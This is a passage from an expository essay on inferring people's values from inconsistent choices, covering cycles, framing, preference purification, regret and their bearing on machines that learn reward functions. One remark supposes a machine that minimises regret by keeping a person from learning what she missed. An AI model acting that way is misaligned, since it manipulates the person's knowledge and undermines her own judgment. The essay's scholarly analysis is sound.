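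The effect was small, and the group that saw no introductory video didn't differ significantly from either of the others. Only 146 of the 259 participants passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group, including only the answers they were extremely confident about. The study used driving clips, so it doesn't show that people judge written answers the same way, though they might. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot is bad at arithmetic might prefer an answer that declines to do the sum.

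The introductory videos presumably didn't change how much anyone cared about speed or safety. If they didn't, people with the same values gave different answers because they believed different things about the car. A program that applied the Bradley–Terry formula to the clips alone would then wrongly infer that their values differed.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that people should judge a machine with its real abilities in mind. They tested this with simulated judges and an agent that crossed a grid near a cliff. When the agent moved at random half the time, it averaged −7.4 points after learning from judges who knew this and −8.5 after learning from judges who expected it to act perfectly. Accurate beliefs also gave the best results when the agent moved at random 30% of the time or never. But when it moved at random 10% of the time, it averaged 3.1 points with judges who expected perfection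 and 1.5 with judges who knew its real ability.

One proposal is to tell people about a machine's known limits, or to show them its latest behaviour between rounds of training. Neither would give people exactly the right belief, because that belief should be about how well the machine will perform after training, which depends partly on the answers they are about to give.

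## Inconsistent choices and the search for the preferences behind them

An analyst who distrusts every model of how people make mistakes might look for choices that contradict each other. If no single standard could make all of a person's choices right, at least one of them seems to be a mistake, and the analyst can infer this without assuming anything about how the person errs. Savage took his own contradictory answers to Allais's problem as evidence that he had made a mistake. But a contradiction doesn't show which choice was the mistake, and sometimes neither was.

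### Reversals, frames and cycles

Economists call Samuelson's consistency condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. For choices from a menu, it requires that someone who picks x when y is available never picks y when x is available. A diner violates it if she takes cake when offered cake and fruit, but takes fruit when offered cake, fruit and yoghurt.

The axiom compares choices two at a time, so it can miss a cycle. *The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026) gives an example with three flats.

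| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance to nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

A tenant who compares flats by counting advantages prefers D to C because D is bigger and has a shorter commute. She prefers E to D because E is bigger and closer to nature, and C to E because C has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. These choices satisfy the weak axiom, because she has never contradicted herself about any one pair. She violates it when she has to choose from all three, because whichever flat she takes is one she has already rejected for another on the list. Economists have a stronger axiom that rules out such cycles directly.

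A cycle can also cost her money. If she would pay an estate agent €10 for each switch, the agent can move her from C to D, from D to E and from E back to C, leaving her in her old flat with €30 less. Consistent preferences would protect her from this, but so would refusing every exchange, even though the flat she ended up with would then depend entirely on the one she started with.

Psychologists have found contradictions that many people share. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over a bet with a small chance of a big prize, but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose a man chooses a 90% chance of $10 over a 30% chance of $30, but would sell the safer bet for $8 and the long shot for no less than $11. His preferences form a cycle: he prefers the long shot to $9.50, $9.50 to the safer bet, and the safer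 bet to the long shot.

Other contradictions come from framing, or how the options are worded. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two health programmes for a disease expected to kill 600. When the descriptions gave the number of people saved, 72% chose to save 200 for certain over a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the descriptions gave the number who would die, only 22% chose the same certain outcome, now worded as 400 deaths. Each person saw only one version, so the study didn't observe anyone choosing inconsistently. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have switched with the wording.

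Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a similar experiment with coffee mugs. Students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had just received the mug and were deciding whether to sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with the same things. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

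### Why no reward function fits

If the tenant's choices are optimal and she would pay each time to get the flat she chose, her reward function must satisfy r(D) > r(C), r(E) > r(D) and r(C) > r(E). Together these imply r(C) > r(C), which is impossible. Giving all three flats the same reward would make every choice optimal, but then she would have no reason to pay to switch.

Even if the analyst allows for noise, no reward function matches the tenant's choices. Suppose she makes each of these choices only 80% of the time. Under Boltzmann choice the odds multiply, so odds of 4 to 1 for D over C and 4 to 1 for E over D imply odds of 16 to 1 for E over C. She would then choose E over C 94% of the time, but she does so only 20% of the time. If the analyst has seen each pair equally often, the rewards that fit best are all equal. He will conclude that she doesn't care which flat she gets and that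 her steady pattern of choice is noise.

Describing the options in more detail can make seemingly inconsistent choices consistent. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter and would pay a little extra to have it. Following the decision theorist Michael Bacharach, they point out that Joe may see himself as choosing between "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back". A reward of 1 for anything at the front and 0 for anything at the back makes all his choices optimal. His choices are inconsistent only if cake at the front is the same option as cake at the back, and Bacharach held that decision theory can't settle which options are the same.

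However, this reward function no longer ranks cake against fruit, and somebody bringing Joe his lunch needs that ranking. If the description can include any detail, nobody can ever be inconsistent, because no two lunches are alike in every respect. The analyst then returns to the greedy explanation, which gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person did.

Sometimes the finer description is right. Thoma notes that a restaurant's decor can change what it is like to eat there, and Sen's polite boy cares whether taking the large apple leaves someone else with the small one. The essay *Do I contradict myself?* describes a person whose favourite film depends on his mood. He would like more control over his moods but doesn't want to be rid of them, so he sees nothing to correct. If he regarded his moods as a distortion, the same film choices would count as inconsistent. A context therefore belongs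 in the description if it matters by the person's own standard, and the choices alone don't reveal whether it does.

### Keeping only what no choice contradicts

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in papers from 2007 and 2009, proposed a cautious way to use inconsistent choices. They separate the objects a person chooses from the "ancillary conditions" of the choice, such as the position of the cake. These conditions may affect her choice, but the analyst treats them as irrelevant to how good the objects are for her. The analyst may rank x above y only if she never picks y when x is available, whatever the conditions.

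This rule breaks cycles. If the tenant takes flat C when all three are available, her earlier ranking of D over C is cancelled, because she has now chosen C when she could have had D. C still ranks above E, and E above D, but neither C nor D ranks above the other. Bernheim and Rangel proved that the remaining rankings never form a cycle as long as the analyst has seen a choice from every menu.

But the rule may leave few rankings in place. Suppose one student values the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. The rule can't rank the mug against any sum in between, so it can't be used to judge whether someone who took her mug and left her $5 made her better off. A single slip also removes a ranking, just as a lasting conflict does. If someone picks the better of two options 99% of the time, the chance that their choices still support that ranking is 37% after 100 choices and about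 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. More data can only remove rankings under this rule, whereas most ways of learning from behaviour improve with more data.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore suggest deleting "suspect" choices, made when something impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out her intentions. If a visitor to London steps in front of a bus because she looked the wrong way, her choice is not evidence that she wanted to be hit. Deleting that choice is easy to defend, but it is harder to say whether the cake at the front of the counter impairs the woman's attention or just reminds her that she likes cake. To decide, the analyst needs a model of mistakes, which the rule had seemed to make unnecessary.

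### The ranking that needs the fewest swaps

Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester (2015) proposed a method that always produces a complete ranking. For each observed choice, the analyst counts how many available options a candidate ranking places above the chosen one, which is the number of swaps needed to bring the choice to the top. The analyst then adopts the ranking with the lowest total across all choices. Taking the worst of ten desserts requires nine swaps and taking the second best requires one, so the method treats the first choice as a larger departure from the ranking.

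Suppose that in a record of 100 choices, x is chosen over y 50 times, y over z 30 times, and z over x 20 times. Each menu has only two options, so every choice that contradicts a given ranking counts as one swap.

| Ranking, best first | Choices it makes mistakes | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | z over x | 20 |
| z, x, y | y over z | 30 |
| x, z, y | y over z, z over x | 50 |
| y, z, x | x over y | 50 |
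| y, x, z | x over y, z over x | 70 |
| z, y, x | x over y, y over z | 80 |

The method picks the ranking x, y, z and classifies the 20 choices of z over x as mistakes because they are rarer. But they are rare only because the canteen seldom offered z and x together, and the person took z every time it did. If the canteen had offered that pair 60 times and she had chosen as before, x, y, z would require 60 swaps and z, x, y would require 30. The analyst would then say that she had been right to prefer z to x and wrong to prefer y to z, although nothing about her had changed. He could correct for the menus by giving each pair equal weight, but then three rankings tie.

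How often a person chooses each option is better evidence when the menu stays the same and her choices vary. If she takes cake on 80 days and fruit on 20, ranking cake first requires 20 swaps and ranking fruit first requires 80, so the method ranks cake first. Treating the fruit days as mistakes is reasonable if her errors are random and fairly rare, but if the cake days are the lapses, that ranking is wrong.

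### Purified preferences

Counting swaps identifies mistakes arithmetically. Many behavioural economists instead use psychology to find them, and try to reconstruct a person's purified preferences, which are the ones she would have acted on without errors of reasoning.

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler popularized the idea with the example of a cafeteria director who has to put some food at the front of the counter. Whatever she puts there will sell better, so she can't defer to what her customers would have chosen anyway. Sunstein and Thaler say that such a planner should make people better off "as judged by themselves", by which they mean the judgments people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

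Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker developed a more exact method, described by Infante and colleagues, for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, and her answers don't all fit expected utility theory. The doctor fits cumulative prospect theory to her answers. In this model, people give distorted weights to probabilities and mind losses more than they welcome equal gains. He then replaces the distorted weights with the true probabilities, removes the extra weight on losses, and chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility. In the language of inverse reinforcement learning, he infers a reward function and a faulty planner together, then gives the same reward function to a planner without the faults. The program that inferred that Alice would rather have reached the vegetarian café purified her preferences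 in much the same way.

Purification works best when people agree on the standard for a good choice. Almost everyone wants the cheapest electricity tariff for an identical supply, so a customer who picks a more expensive one has probably made a mistake. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin showed how bets can reveal false beliefs in a similar way. Suppose a man who prefers more money to less would rather win £10 if a fair die shows six than if it shows one, because there hasn't been a six for a while. His bet reveals a belief that sixes are due, and an analyst can correct that belief without changing his values. There is no such agreed standard for ranking cake against fruit for Joe.

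### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes such a ranking anyway. Joe's purified preferences must be the same in every context, because if they also changed with the position of the cake, the cafeteria director couldn't use them to decide where to put it. They must also be Joe's own judgments, so their consistency can't come from an external measure like price. Joe must therefore have a hidden capacity to reason his way to a complete and consistent ranking. Infante and colleagues call this capacity an inner rational agent, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what it wants.

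They think no good psychology supports this picture. An economist who explains Joe's errors by his attention and hunger still has to explain his correct choices, rather than take them for granted. Theories that divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one don't explain them either. The slow system probably evolved later, to help the fast one with difficult problems, and there is no reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences on its own.

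Their main argument uses a character called SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows everything that fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But his knowledge and values may not determine how much enjoyment a little health is worth. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front of the counter, and acting on it breaks no rule of sound reasoning. Removing all of Joe's errors may therefore leave his choices just as dependent on how the food is arranged.

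If a truly rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference between cake and fruit, arbitrarily if necessary. The director cannot find out which preference this imaginary person would invent, and it makes little sense to say that Joe had it all along.

The doctor's method faces the same objection. People who overweight a 1% chance have usually just read that it is 1%, and would say so if asked. They choose *as if* they had misjudged the probability, but this doesn't show that they made that error, or any other. Infante and colleagues would accept the method as "regularisation", which means tidying data to fit a model. An economist studying where unemployed people live may have to record one address for a man with two homes, without claiming that it is his true home. Similarly, a doctor who has to decide today might reasonably use the tidied preferences,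 as long as he doesn't claim they are what the patient really wanted.

This distinction matters for machines that learn values, because a reward function always ranks options completely and consistently. A program that infers a reward function from Joe's lunches will assign one number to cake and another to fruit, whether or not anything in Joe's mind corresponds to the difference.

### Hausman's reply

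Daniel Hausman, who had defended purification in a 2012 book, replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. His example is a man who cares about his health and appearance, sometimes binges on sugar, and deeply regrets it afterwards. Hausman thinks these facts about an ordinary person are enough to show that the man would choose fruit over cake if he were fully rational. An observer doesn't have to suppose that anything inside the man has already weighed the considerations. Hausman also suggested eliciting preferences in experiments that present the options without bias.

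Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) respond in *‘On the Econ within’* by adding detail to the example. Joe cares about his health and appearance, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be slaves to their resolutions. In front of the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. In the cafeteria, he would regret having to eat fruit if he had brought too little money for cake. He weighs the same concerns in both places but reaches different conclusions. Asking him which conclusion represents his true self doesn't help, since his answer may also depend on where he is.

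They also doubt that an unbiased experiment exists. To find out which of two bets someone prefers, an experimenter can ask them to choose one or to price both. Neither method looks biased, yet for some pairs of bets the two methods reliably give different answers.

Hausman's example and the one from Infante and colleagues can both be right, because they describe different people. A man who regrets his binges wherever he is, even while eating, gives good evidence that eating the cake fails by his own standard, but a man whose regret depends on whether there is a mirror does not. Infante and colleagues have shown that purification can't assume everyone has a settled ranking to recover, but not that nobody has one. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) defends these theories against several objections, including the one from inner rational agents.

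### The nearest coherent version of a person

Another defence uses a different meaning of "rational". Infante and colleagues have in mind *procedural* rationality, which depends on how a person arrived at her preferences. Structural rationality, an idea the philosopher John Broome developed in detail, depends only on whether her attitudes fit together. A friend could make her structurally rational by pointing out a clash between her attitudes, without her having reasoned at all. On this defence, her purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to her real ones, so there is no need to find a coherent version of her inside her.

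Suppose the woman in the canteen intends to stay healthy, and believes that this requires choosing fruit and that the choice is up to her, but intends to have cake. One of Broome's requirements is that people intend whatever they believe is necessary to achieve their ends. She would satisfy it if she changed her intention from cake to fruit. So she would prefer fruit if she were coherent, which agrees with Hausman.

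But giving up her intention to stay healthy would also satisfy the requirement with a single change, and it would make cake her purified preference. Supporters of the defence can reply that this would clash with her other intentions, such as walking to work at seventy. Where that doesn't settle the matter, they choose between the changes using general knowledge about what is good for people, such as the fact that health usually is. They can use this other evidence because they treat coherent preferences as good evidence of her welfare, rather than claiming that her welfare consists in satisfying them.

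This avoids the inner rational agent, but it lets common opinion about health determine what she "really" prefers whenever her own attitudes leave it open. That opinion may well be correct, but it is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it is not her judgment. The answer is also unstable, because if she has cake tomorrow and stops caring about her health while eating it, she is already coherent and cake becomes her purified preference. The word "closest" has the same problem as counting swaps. One deep commitment might deserve more weight than a dozen passing wishes, and nobody has settled how much more.

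### Four principles that conflict

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, present the problem as an impossibility result. They identify four axioms behind the ways in which economists infer welfare from choice. A context here is any feature of the situation that affects what someone chooses but that the theorist considers irrelevant to her welfare. In plain terms, the axioms are:

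- *Normative individualism.* One option is better for a person than another only if she would choose it in at least one context, and it is better if she would choose it in all of them.
- *Behavioural context-independence.* She makes the same choice in every context.
- *Normative context-independence.* What is better for her is the same in every context.
- *Consumer sovereignty.* In each context, whatever she chooses is better for her.

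The three axioms conflict only when choices depend on context. If someone always takes cake over fruit, normative individualism implies that he is better off with cake, and the other two axioms hold as well. Joe, however, takes whichever food is at the front. Consumer sovereignty then implies that cake is better for him when cake is at the front and that fruit is better when fruit is, while normative context-independence implies that the same food is better in both cases. The theorist has to give up one of these two axioms, and normative individualism doesn't determine which, because it applies only to pairs of options where choices don't vary.

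Purification keeps the normative axiom that preferences should not depend on context. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that the case for this axiom is limited once behaviour depends on context, and conclude that a general method for inferring true preferences from incoherent choices might be impossible. Their argument is hard to dispute, but it doesn't rule out a good argument in a particular case, like the electricity tariffs, where there are independent grounds for saying that context shouldn't matter.

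Normative individualism is also a stronger assumption than it looks. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows that someone who always takes cake really values fruit, and normative individualism rules this out. This is mostly an advantage, since it excludes β = −1 for anyone whose choices never vary. But it also implies that a smoker who has never refused a cigarette in any context is better off smoking, however much she wishes she could stop.

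In the later paper *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) ask theorists to state which of these values they rely on. In one of their examples, a voter is swayed by how often he sees Smith on social media, a candidate whose team has artificially raised his visibility there. A theorist may assume that this manipulation ought to count against Smith, but the voter might consider it fair campaigning. If the theorist corrects the vote to account for the manipulation, she may be replacing the voter's standard with her own.

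Robert Sugden, a critic of the inner rational agent, gives up normative context-independence instead. He proposes that economists stop trying to measure welfare and aim to give people more opportunities to choose, however much their choices vary. This approach respects Joe's choices in both moods. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev object that it never counts a choice as an error, even when an addict says she has lost control or a shop uses scent to change what its customers want. They propose a weaker version of consumer sovereignty, which they call consumer autonomy, and recommend that economists work more on defining error than on defining welfare.

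### Values with gaps in them

Thoma grants the purifiers, for the sake of argument, that rational people satisfy expected utility theory. She also thinks the tenant who keeps paying to move between flats has a reason to settle on a consistent ranking. But she denies that there is already a fact about which ranking it should be. She calls the opposite view the precision fallacy, because it infers that if a person ought to have precise preferences, an economist can measure her welfare precisely before she has formed them.

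People's values can be imprecise in more than one way. The tenant may know exactly what she thinks of large flats and of short commutes, but have no settled view of how many square metres would make up for ten more minutes on a train. She counts advantages in order to decide, and that rule produces the cycle. Her individual desires may also be vague. She might be shown a long row of flats, identical except that each has one more ornate golden door handle than the last. She doesn't care about the difference between neighbouring flats, since one handle can't turn a tasteful flat into a tacky one. Yet she clearly prefers the flat at the tasteful end to the one at the tacky end. A consistent ranking would require her to draw a line between two neighbouring flats, but her values don't determine where.

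If the tenant's values have gaps like these, she might choose C today and D tomorrow without either choice being a mistake. According to a blog post published by LSE, inconsistent choices may reflect different but equally permissible ways of balancing what matters to someone, so an economist needs specific grounds, such as a false belief, before calling one of them an error. As Thoma says, Bernheim and Rangel can then be right not to rank some options. But their rule leaves options unranked both when the person's values have a gap and when she has made a mistake, so it can't be used to distinguish the two.

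The philosopher Ruth Chang explains hard choices differently. She thinks two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Suppose a woman has job offers as a nurse and as a carpenter, and after long thought finds neither job better. If the jobs were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year for nursing would make it the better job. The raise doesn't settle her choice, so the jobs weren't equal.

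No reward function can represent her position. Suppose she would take either job with probability one half, and would still do so after the £100 raise. Under Boltzmann choice, all three offers must then have the same value, so the £100 must be worth nothing to her. But if she were choosing between two nursing jobs that were identical except that one paid £100 more, she would take the better-paid one every time.

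Chang also thinks that a person facing such a choice can commit herself to one option, and that the commitment gives her a new reason to choose it. If the woman commits herself to nursing, it may become right for her. Her initial choice was then poor evidence of what she had valued before, although her later choices are good evidence of what she values now. An analyst who fits one fixed reward function to all her choices will conclude that she had preferred nursing all along.

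On the mistake view of correctness, "I should be a nurse" is correct only if taking the other job would be a mistake. If it wouldn't, neither job is the correct choice, and taking either would be fine. She could still be wrong to think that one was obviously better. A series of choices can also be a mistake even if no single choice in it is, as when someone retrains as a carpenter, then as a nurse, then as a carpenter again, and never works as either. So on this view, the fact that choices conflict doesn't show that one of them was wrong.

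### Values that change

Choices made at different times can conflict because the person has changed. *Which choices merit deference* gives the example of Norah, who picks an apple when asked what she will want to eat in a week, but takes a Snickers bar when the day comes. Like Alex's smoking, the Snickers may be a lapse or a change of heart. But if her values never determined how to weigh health against pleasure, hunger may have settled a choice that could reasonably go either way, in which case neither choice was a mistake.

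The difference matters when a method pools choices made at different times. Suppose the woman in the canteen took cake at her first 60 lunches, changed her mind about sugar, and took fruit at the next 40. Ranking cake first requires 40 swaps and ranking fruit first requires 60, so a method that picks the ranking with the fewest swaps puts cake first and counts every lunch since she changed her mind as an error. A machine that relied on that ranking would bring her cake. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would not rank the two, although she has a clear preference today.

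A sudden switch from cake to fruit after lunch 60 is weak evidence that her preferences changed rather than that she habitually lapses, since lapses would tend to scatter the fruit days among the cake days. But the canteen may have moved the cake to the back of the counter that week, which would produce the same switch without any change in what she cares about.

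## Telling mistakes from values by regret, revision and stated principles

An analyst could simply ask the woman whether she changed her mind about sugar or only stopped noticing the cake. Interpreting her answer requires a normative assumption, but some normative assumptions are much safer than others.

### Bets that expose a false belief

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, describe a person choosing between two bets on a fair coin. If she bets on heads and heads comes up, she wins $1 with probability 0.55. If she bets on tails and tails comes up, she wins $1 with probability 0.45. The tails bet looks better to her only if she thinks the chance of tails is above 55%, so choosing it reveals that belief. By varying the terms, an experimenter can find her exact belief. Suppose she gives tails a 50% chance before any flips, 55% after six heads in a row,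 and 45% after six tails. Then she is committing the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a side is due when it hasn't come up for a while.

The inference assumes that she prefers a higher chance of winning and that she likes a dollar equally well however the coin lands. Someone with accurate beliefs who enjoyed betting on a change could place the same bets. Köszegi and Rabin call the assumption that the value of money doesn't depend on coin flips "painfully reasonable", and it is hard to disagree. But the assumption is still normative, because no series of bets could establish it, and without it her bets contain no mistake.

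An analyst who assumes that a person believes in the gambler's fallacy can learn more from her other choices. Suppose that after six heads she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails she asks for the reverse. If she believes in the fallacy, she likes blueberries more, but if she just has odd tastes about coins, her choices don't show which berry she prefers.

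The same reasoning applies to Fiona and Giles, who have identical attitudes to money and risk, but Fiona believes in the gambler's fallacy. After six heads, she would rather have $9 on heads and $11 on tails than $11 on heads and $9.10 on tails, although the second gamble pays 5 cents more on average. An economist who ignored the fallacy would conclude that she sometimes preferred less money, but one who allows for it can infer her preferences as confidently as Giles's.

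Economists might object that this brings in an assumption they can't observe. Köszegi and Rabin reply that ordinary revealed preference does too. If a woman always picks cake over a painful death, her choices are still consistent with her preferring the death when somebody else imposes it on her. No choice of hers could refute this, because it concerns only cases where she doesn't choose. Economists are right to ignore the possibility, but their reasons don't come from her behaviour.

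The method has limits even for beliefs. An investor may bet that the stock market will fall because she would need the money more after a fall, not because she expects one. A bigger limit is that nobody can check the woman's values the way they can check a coin.

Bets on one's own future behaviour come closer to what the analyst wants. An experimenter can let someone attach a small payment to one of her future options, which she collects only if she later chooses that option. If she always attaches it to exercise and then always watches television, she is losing money through a false belief about herself. If she would also choose in advance to have exercise as her only option, the natural explanation is that she overestimates her self-control. (If she watches television only three times in four, the bet may be sensible, since the payment gives her a reason to exercise. Köszegi and Rabin say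 they found no way to elicit beliefs in such cases.)

Yet knowing that someone was wrong about herself doesn't always show what she values. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who would choose in advance to give birth without anaesthetics, and predicts that she will, but asks for them during labour. Perhaps she couldn't imagine the pain beforehand, in which case her later choice serves her better. Or perhaps she still wanted a natural birth but couldn't resist relief, in which case her earlier choice does. Both explanations fit her false prediction, so someone who wants to help her can't tell from it which choice to follow.

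### Asking people which rules they want to follow

Savage settled his own case by appealing to a principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, the opportunity to do the same for six principles of choice:

- *Irrelevant alternatives.* If you pick one lottery from three, you also pick it when one of the other two is missing.
- *Dominance.* You pick the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount.
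- *Transitivity.* If you pick A over B and B over C, you pick A over C.
- *Independence.* Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change which you pick.
- *Branch independence.* If two lotteries share a part, swapping it for another shared part doesn't change which you pick.
- *Consistency.* You make the same choice again when you face the same pair.

Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, which could pay up to $30. Each person decided whether to let a rule choose for her or to choose for herself. If she adopted transitivity, for instance, and picked A over B and B over C, the rule would pick A over C. She then made 33 choices between actual lotteries. The experimenters had taken these choices from earlier studies because people tend to break the rules when making them. Finally, she saw each rule she had broken beside the choices that broke it. She could change the choices,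 drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. Any of her decisions, original or revised, might determine her payment.

| Rule | Adopted it | Broke it, among adopters | Violations where they changed lotteries | Violations where they dropped the rule | Violations where they kept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
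| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |

Across the 468 violations, people changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47%, dropped the rule in 13%, and kept both despite the conflict in 37%. In the remaining 3%, they changed both, or changed their lottery choices but still broke the rule.

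People might adopt any rule that an experimenter shows them. To test this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as picking C over A after picking A over B and B over C. Only about 11% adopted these opposite rules, so the support for the real rules was mostly sincere. But people who adopted a rule broke it no less often than those who didn't (30% versus 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance). An analyst who saw only the lottery choices could not have told who accepted the rules.

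Nielsen and Rehbeck treat these revisions as corrections, so by their count most mistakes were in the lottery choices and a minority were in the rules. This reading is persuasive for consistency and irrelevant alternatives, where people revised more than three quarters of their violations. It is weaker for independence, the axiom that Savage and Allais disputed, because people left nearly half of those conflicts in place. They may have rejected the rule, misunderstood the explanation, or been tired. In a version of the experiment that charged $1 for choosing without a rule, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 65% at their last.

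The opposite rules also provide a check on the revisions. When people had adopted one of these rules and broken it, they changed their lotteries to obey it in 20% of cases. Hardly anyone can really value such a rule, so some revisions must be mistakes. The problem was much worse in an online version with 500 people, where participants changed their lotteries to fit independence in 31% of violations and to fit its opposite in 31% too. Scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people look past a tempting wrong answer, also cast doubt on the revisions. People with below-average scores revised their lotteries to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it (36% against 17%), while people with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either.

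Participants in the experiment could revise only choices that broke a rule. If someone changed her answers at random, some of her changes would therefore have counted as corrections and none as new errors. Nielsen and Rehbeck left out screens for revising choices that obeyed a rule because they expected people to tire of them. That was reasonable, but a few such screens would have shown how often people revise their choices for no reason.

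### When an argument changes people's minds

Slovic and Tversky had tried another approach in 1974. They gave 29 people choices like Allais's, then showed each person an argument for the answer they had rejected. Breaking Savage's principle was still the most common response afterwards. The sample was small and no money was at stake, but a later experiment with 147 volunteers at the University of Osnabrück, whose payments depended on their choices, had much the same result. At first, 60 of them broke the principle, and 32 of these switched to obeying it after reading Savage's case. But of the 87 who had obeyed it, 31 adopted Allais's answers after reading his case, and two broke the principle in the opposite way. In the end, 61 people broke the principle, and 50 of them chose as Allais recommended, taking certainty in one problem and the bigger gamble in the other.

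If revising always corrects a mistake, then about as many people were mistaken to obey the principle as were mistaken to break it. That could be true, because people may differ in what they care about. But many people may instead be undecided and go along with the last argument they read. Giving everyone both arguments in random order, and asking again a month later, would help distinguish these explanations.

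These results may differ from Nielsen and Rehbeck's because people were looking at different things. A rule about coloured circles can seem obviously right to someone who hasn't thought of the cases where following it would be bad for her. An argument about particular gambles shows her such a case, but it also exposes her to whatever is tempting about that case, and it comes from an experimenter she may not want to contradict. It isn't clear which setting helps people see their own values better.

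Mongin (2019) reviews a short series of experiments from the 1970s that elicited people's reasons as well as their choices, and recommends that decision theorists revive the method. Reasons can distinguish values from mistakes when people don't revise their choices. Someone who keeps Allais's answers because she would torment herself after turning down a certain $500,000 and winning nothing is expressing a concern that the ticket table leaves out, whereas someone who keeps them because she misread a probability is making a mistake.

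Savage gave his reasons, and the case is still disputed. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, by Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, examines the structure of his reasoning in light of economists' claims to identify the latent preferences of people who violate the usual requirements of rationality. A revision shows what someone prefers after thinking about it, but an analyst interpreting her earlier choices needs to know whether she already had that preference when she made them.

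### Taking regret at its word

Stuart Armstrong, who proved the impossibility theorem with Mindermann, has proposed the normative assumption that people who express regret mean it. People constantly make this assumption about each other. If the woman says on each of the four days she takes cake that she shouldn't have had it, and she never regrets Friday's fruit, the assumption rules out all three degenerate explanations of her week. It doesn't rule out the friend's account, that she usually gives in to cake.

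Armstrong's example shows how assuming that regret is accurate narrows the possible pairs of planner and reward. A person receives either a sword or an iPhone, each with a 50% chance. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. Let α be the extra reward she gets from having the sword instead of the phone. Since chance picked the gift, her words are her only actions, and they are compatible with any value of α, because she may just find it rewarding to say "happy" when she receives a sword. If her regret is accurate, α can't be negative.

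This still doesn't show that she is rational. She might want the sword, want to lie about it, and be so bad at getting what she wants that she tells the truth by accident. Armstrong makes that less plausible by letting her act to influence which gift she gets. If she tries to get the sword and then says she is happy with it, a planner that always works against her reward no longer fits. The remaining alternative is a planner that works for her when she seeks gifts and against her when she speaks. That planner is more complicated, so a preference for simple explanations gives some reason to think she is rational, especially if the pattern repeats.

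But people don't always mean what they say about regret, and even sincere regret can be mistaken. A man who turns down an overpriced insurance policy may regret it after a fire, although the decision was sensible given what he knew. Someone thanking an elderly relative for a present will say they are delighted with it, whether or not they like it. In an office where everyone is dieting, people may say "I shouldn't have" after eating cake simply because it is customary. And Bob, the smoker in denial about the risks, expresses no regret.

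An analyst can add exceptions for cases like these. He might count regret about a decision ("I knew it was wrong when I did it") but not regret about bad luck, or discount what people say to the giver of a present. But with enough exceptions, the assumption becomes as complicated as the biases it was meant to identify, and simplicity no longer helps. Giving regret too much weight is also dangerous, because a machine that tried only to minimise regret could succeed by making sure the woman never found out what she had missed.

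In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong looks for something broader behind these judgments. Nearly everybody calls it a bias when an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, affects what people will pay. Suppose instead that the seller compliments some customers and insults others, and the ones he compliments offer more. That seems partly reasonable. If he also broadcasts the encounter, paying less after an insult seems entirely reasonable. The effect on the price might be the same in all three cases, but people judge them differently because they think public humiliation is relevant to what people care about and random numbers aren't.

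Armstrong suggests that people make these distinctions using stories about themselves, in which a few deep emotions matter and small, isolated preferences are quirks. He would first train a machine to recognise the main emotions and stories, then have it use them to interpret what people say about their values. He concedes that the stories are inconsistent and that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently. This plausibly describes how people tell a value from a bias, but it is riskier as a standard, because the machine would treat a small, isolated but genuine preference as a malfunction. A commenter on the proposal makes a similar point about people who, like the tenant with the three flats, pay for a series of trades that takes them back to where they started. They might enjoy the trades, and the only reason to think otherwise is a view about what people tend to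 care about.

### Inferring values from other values

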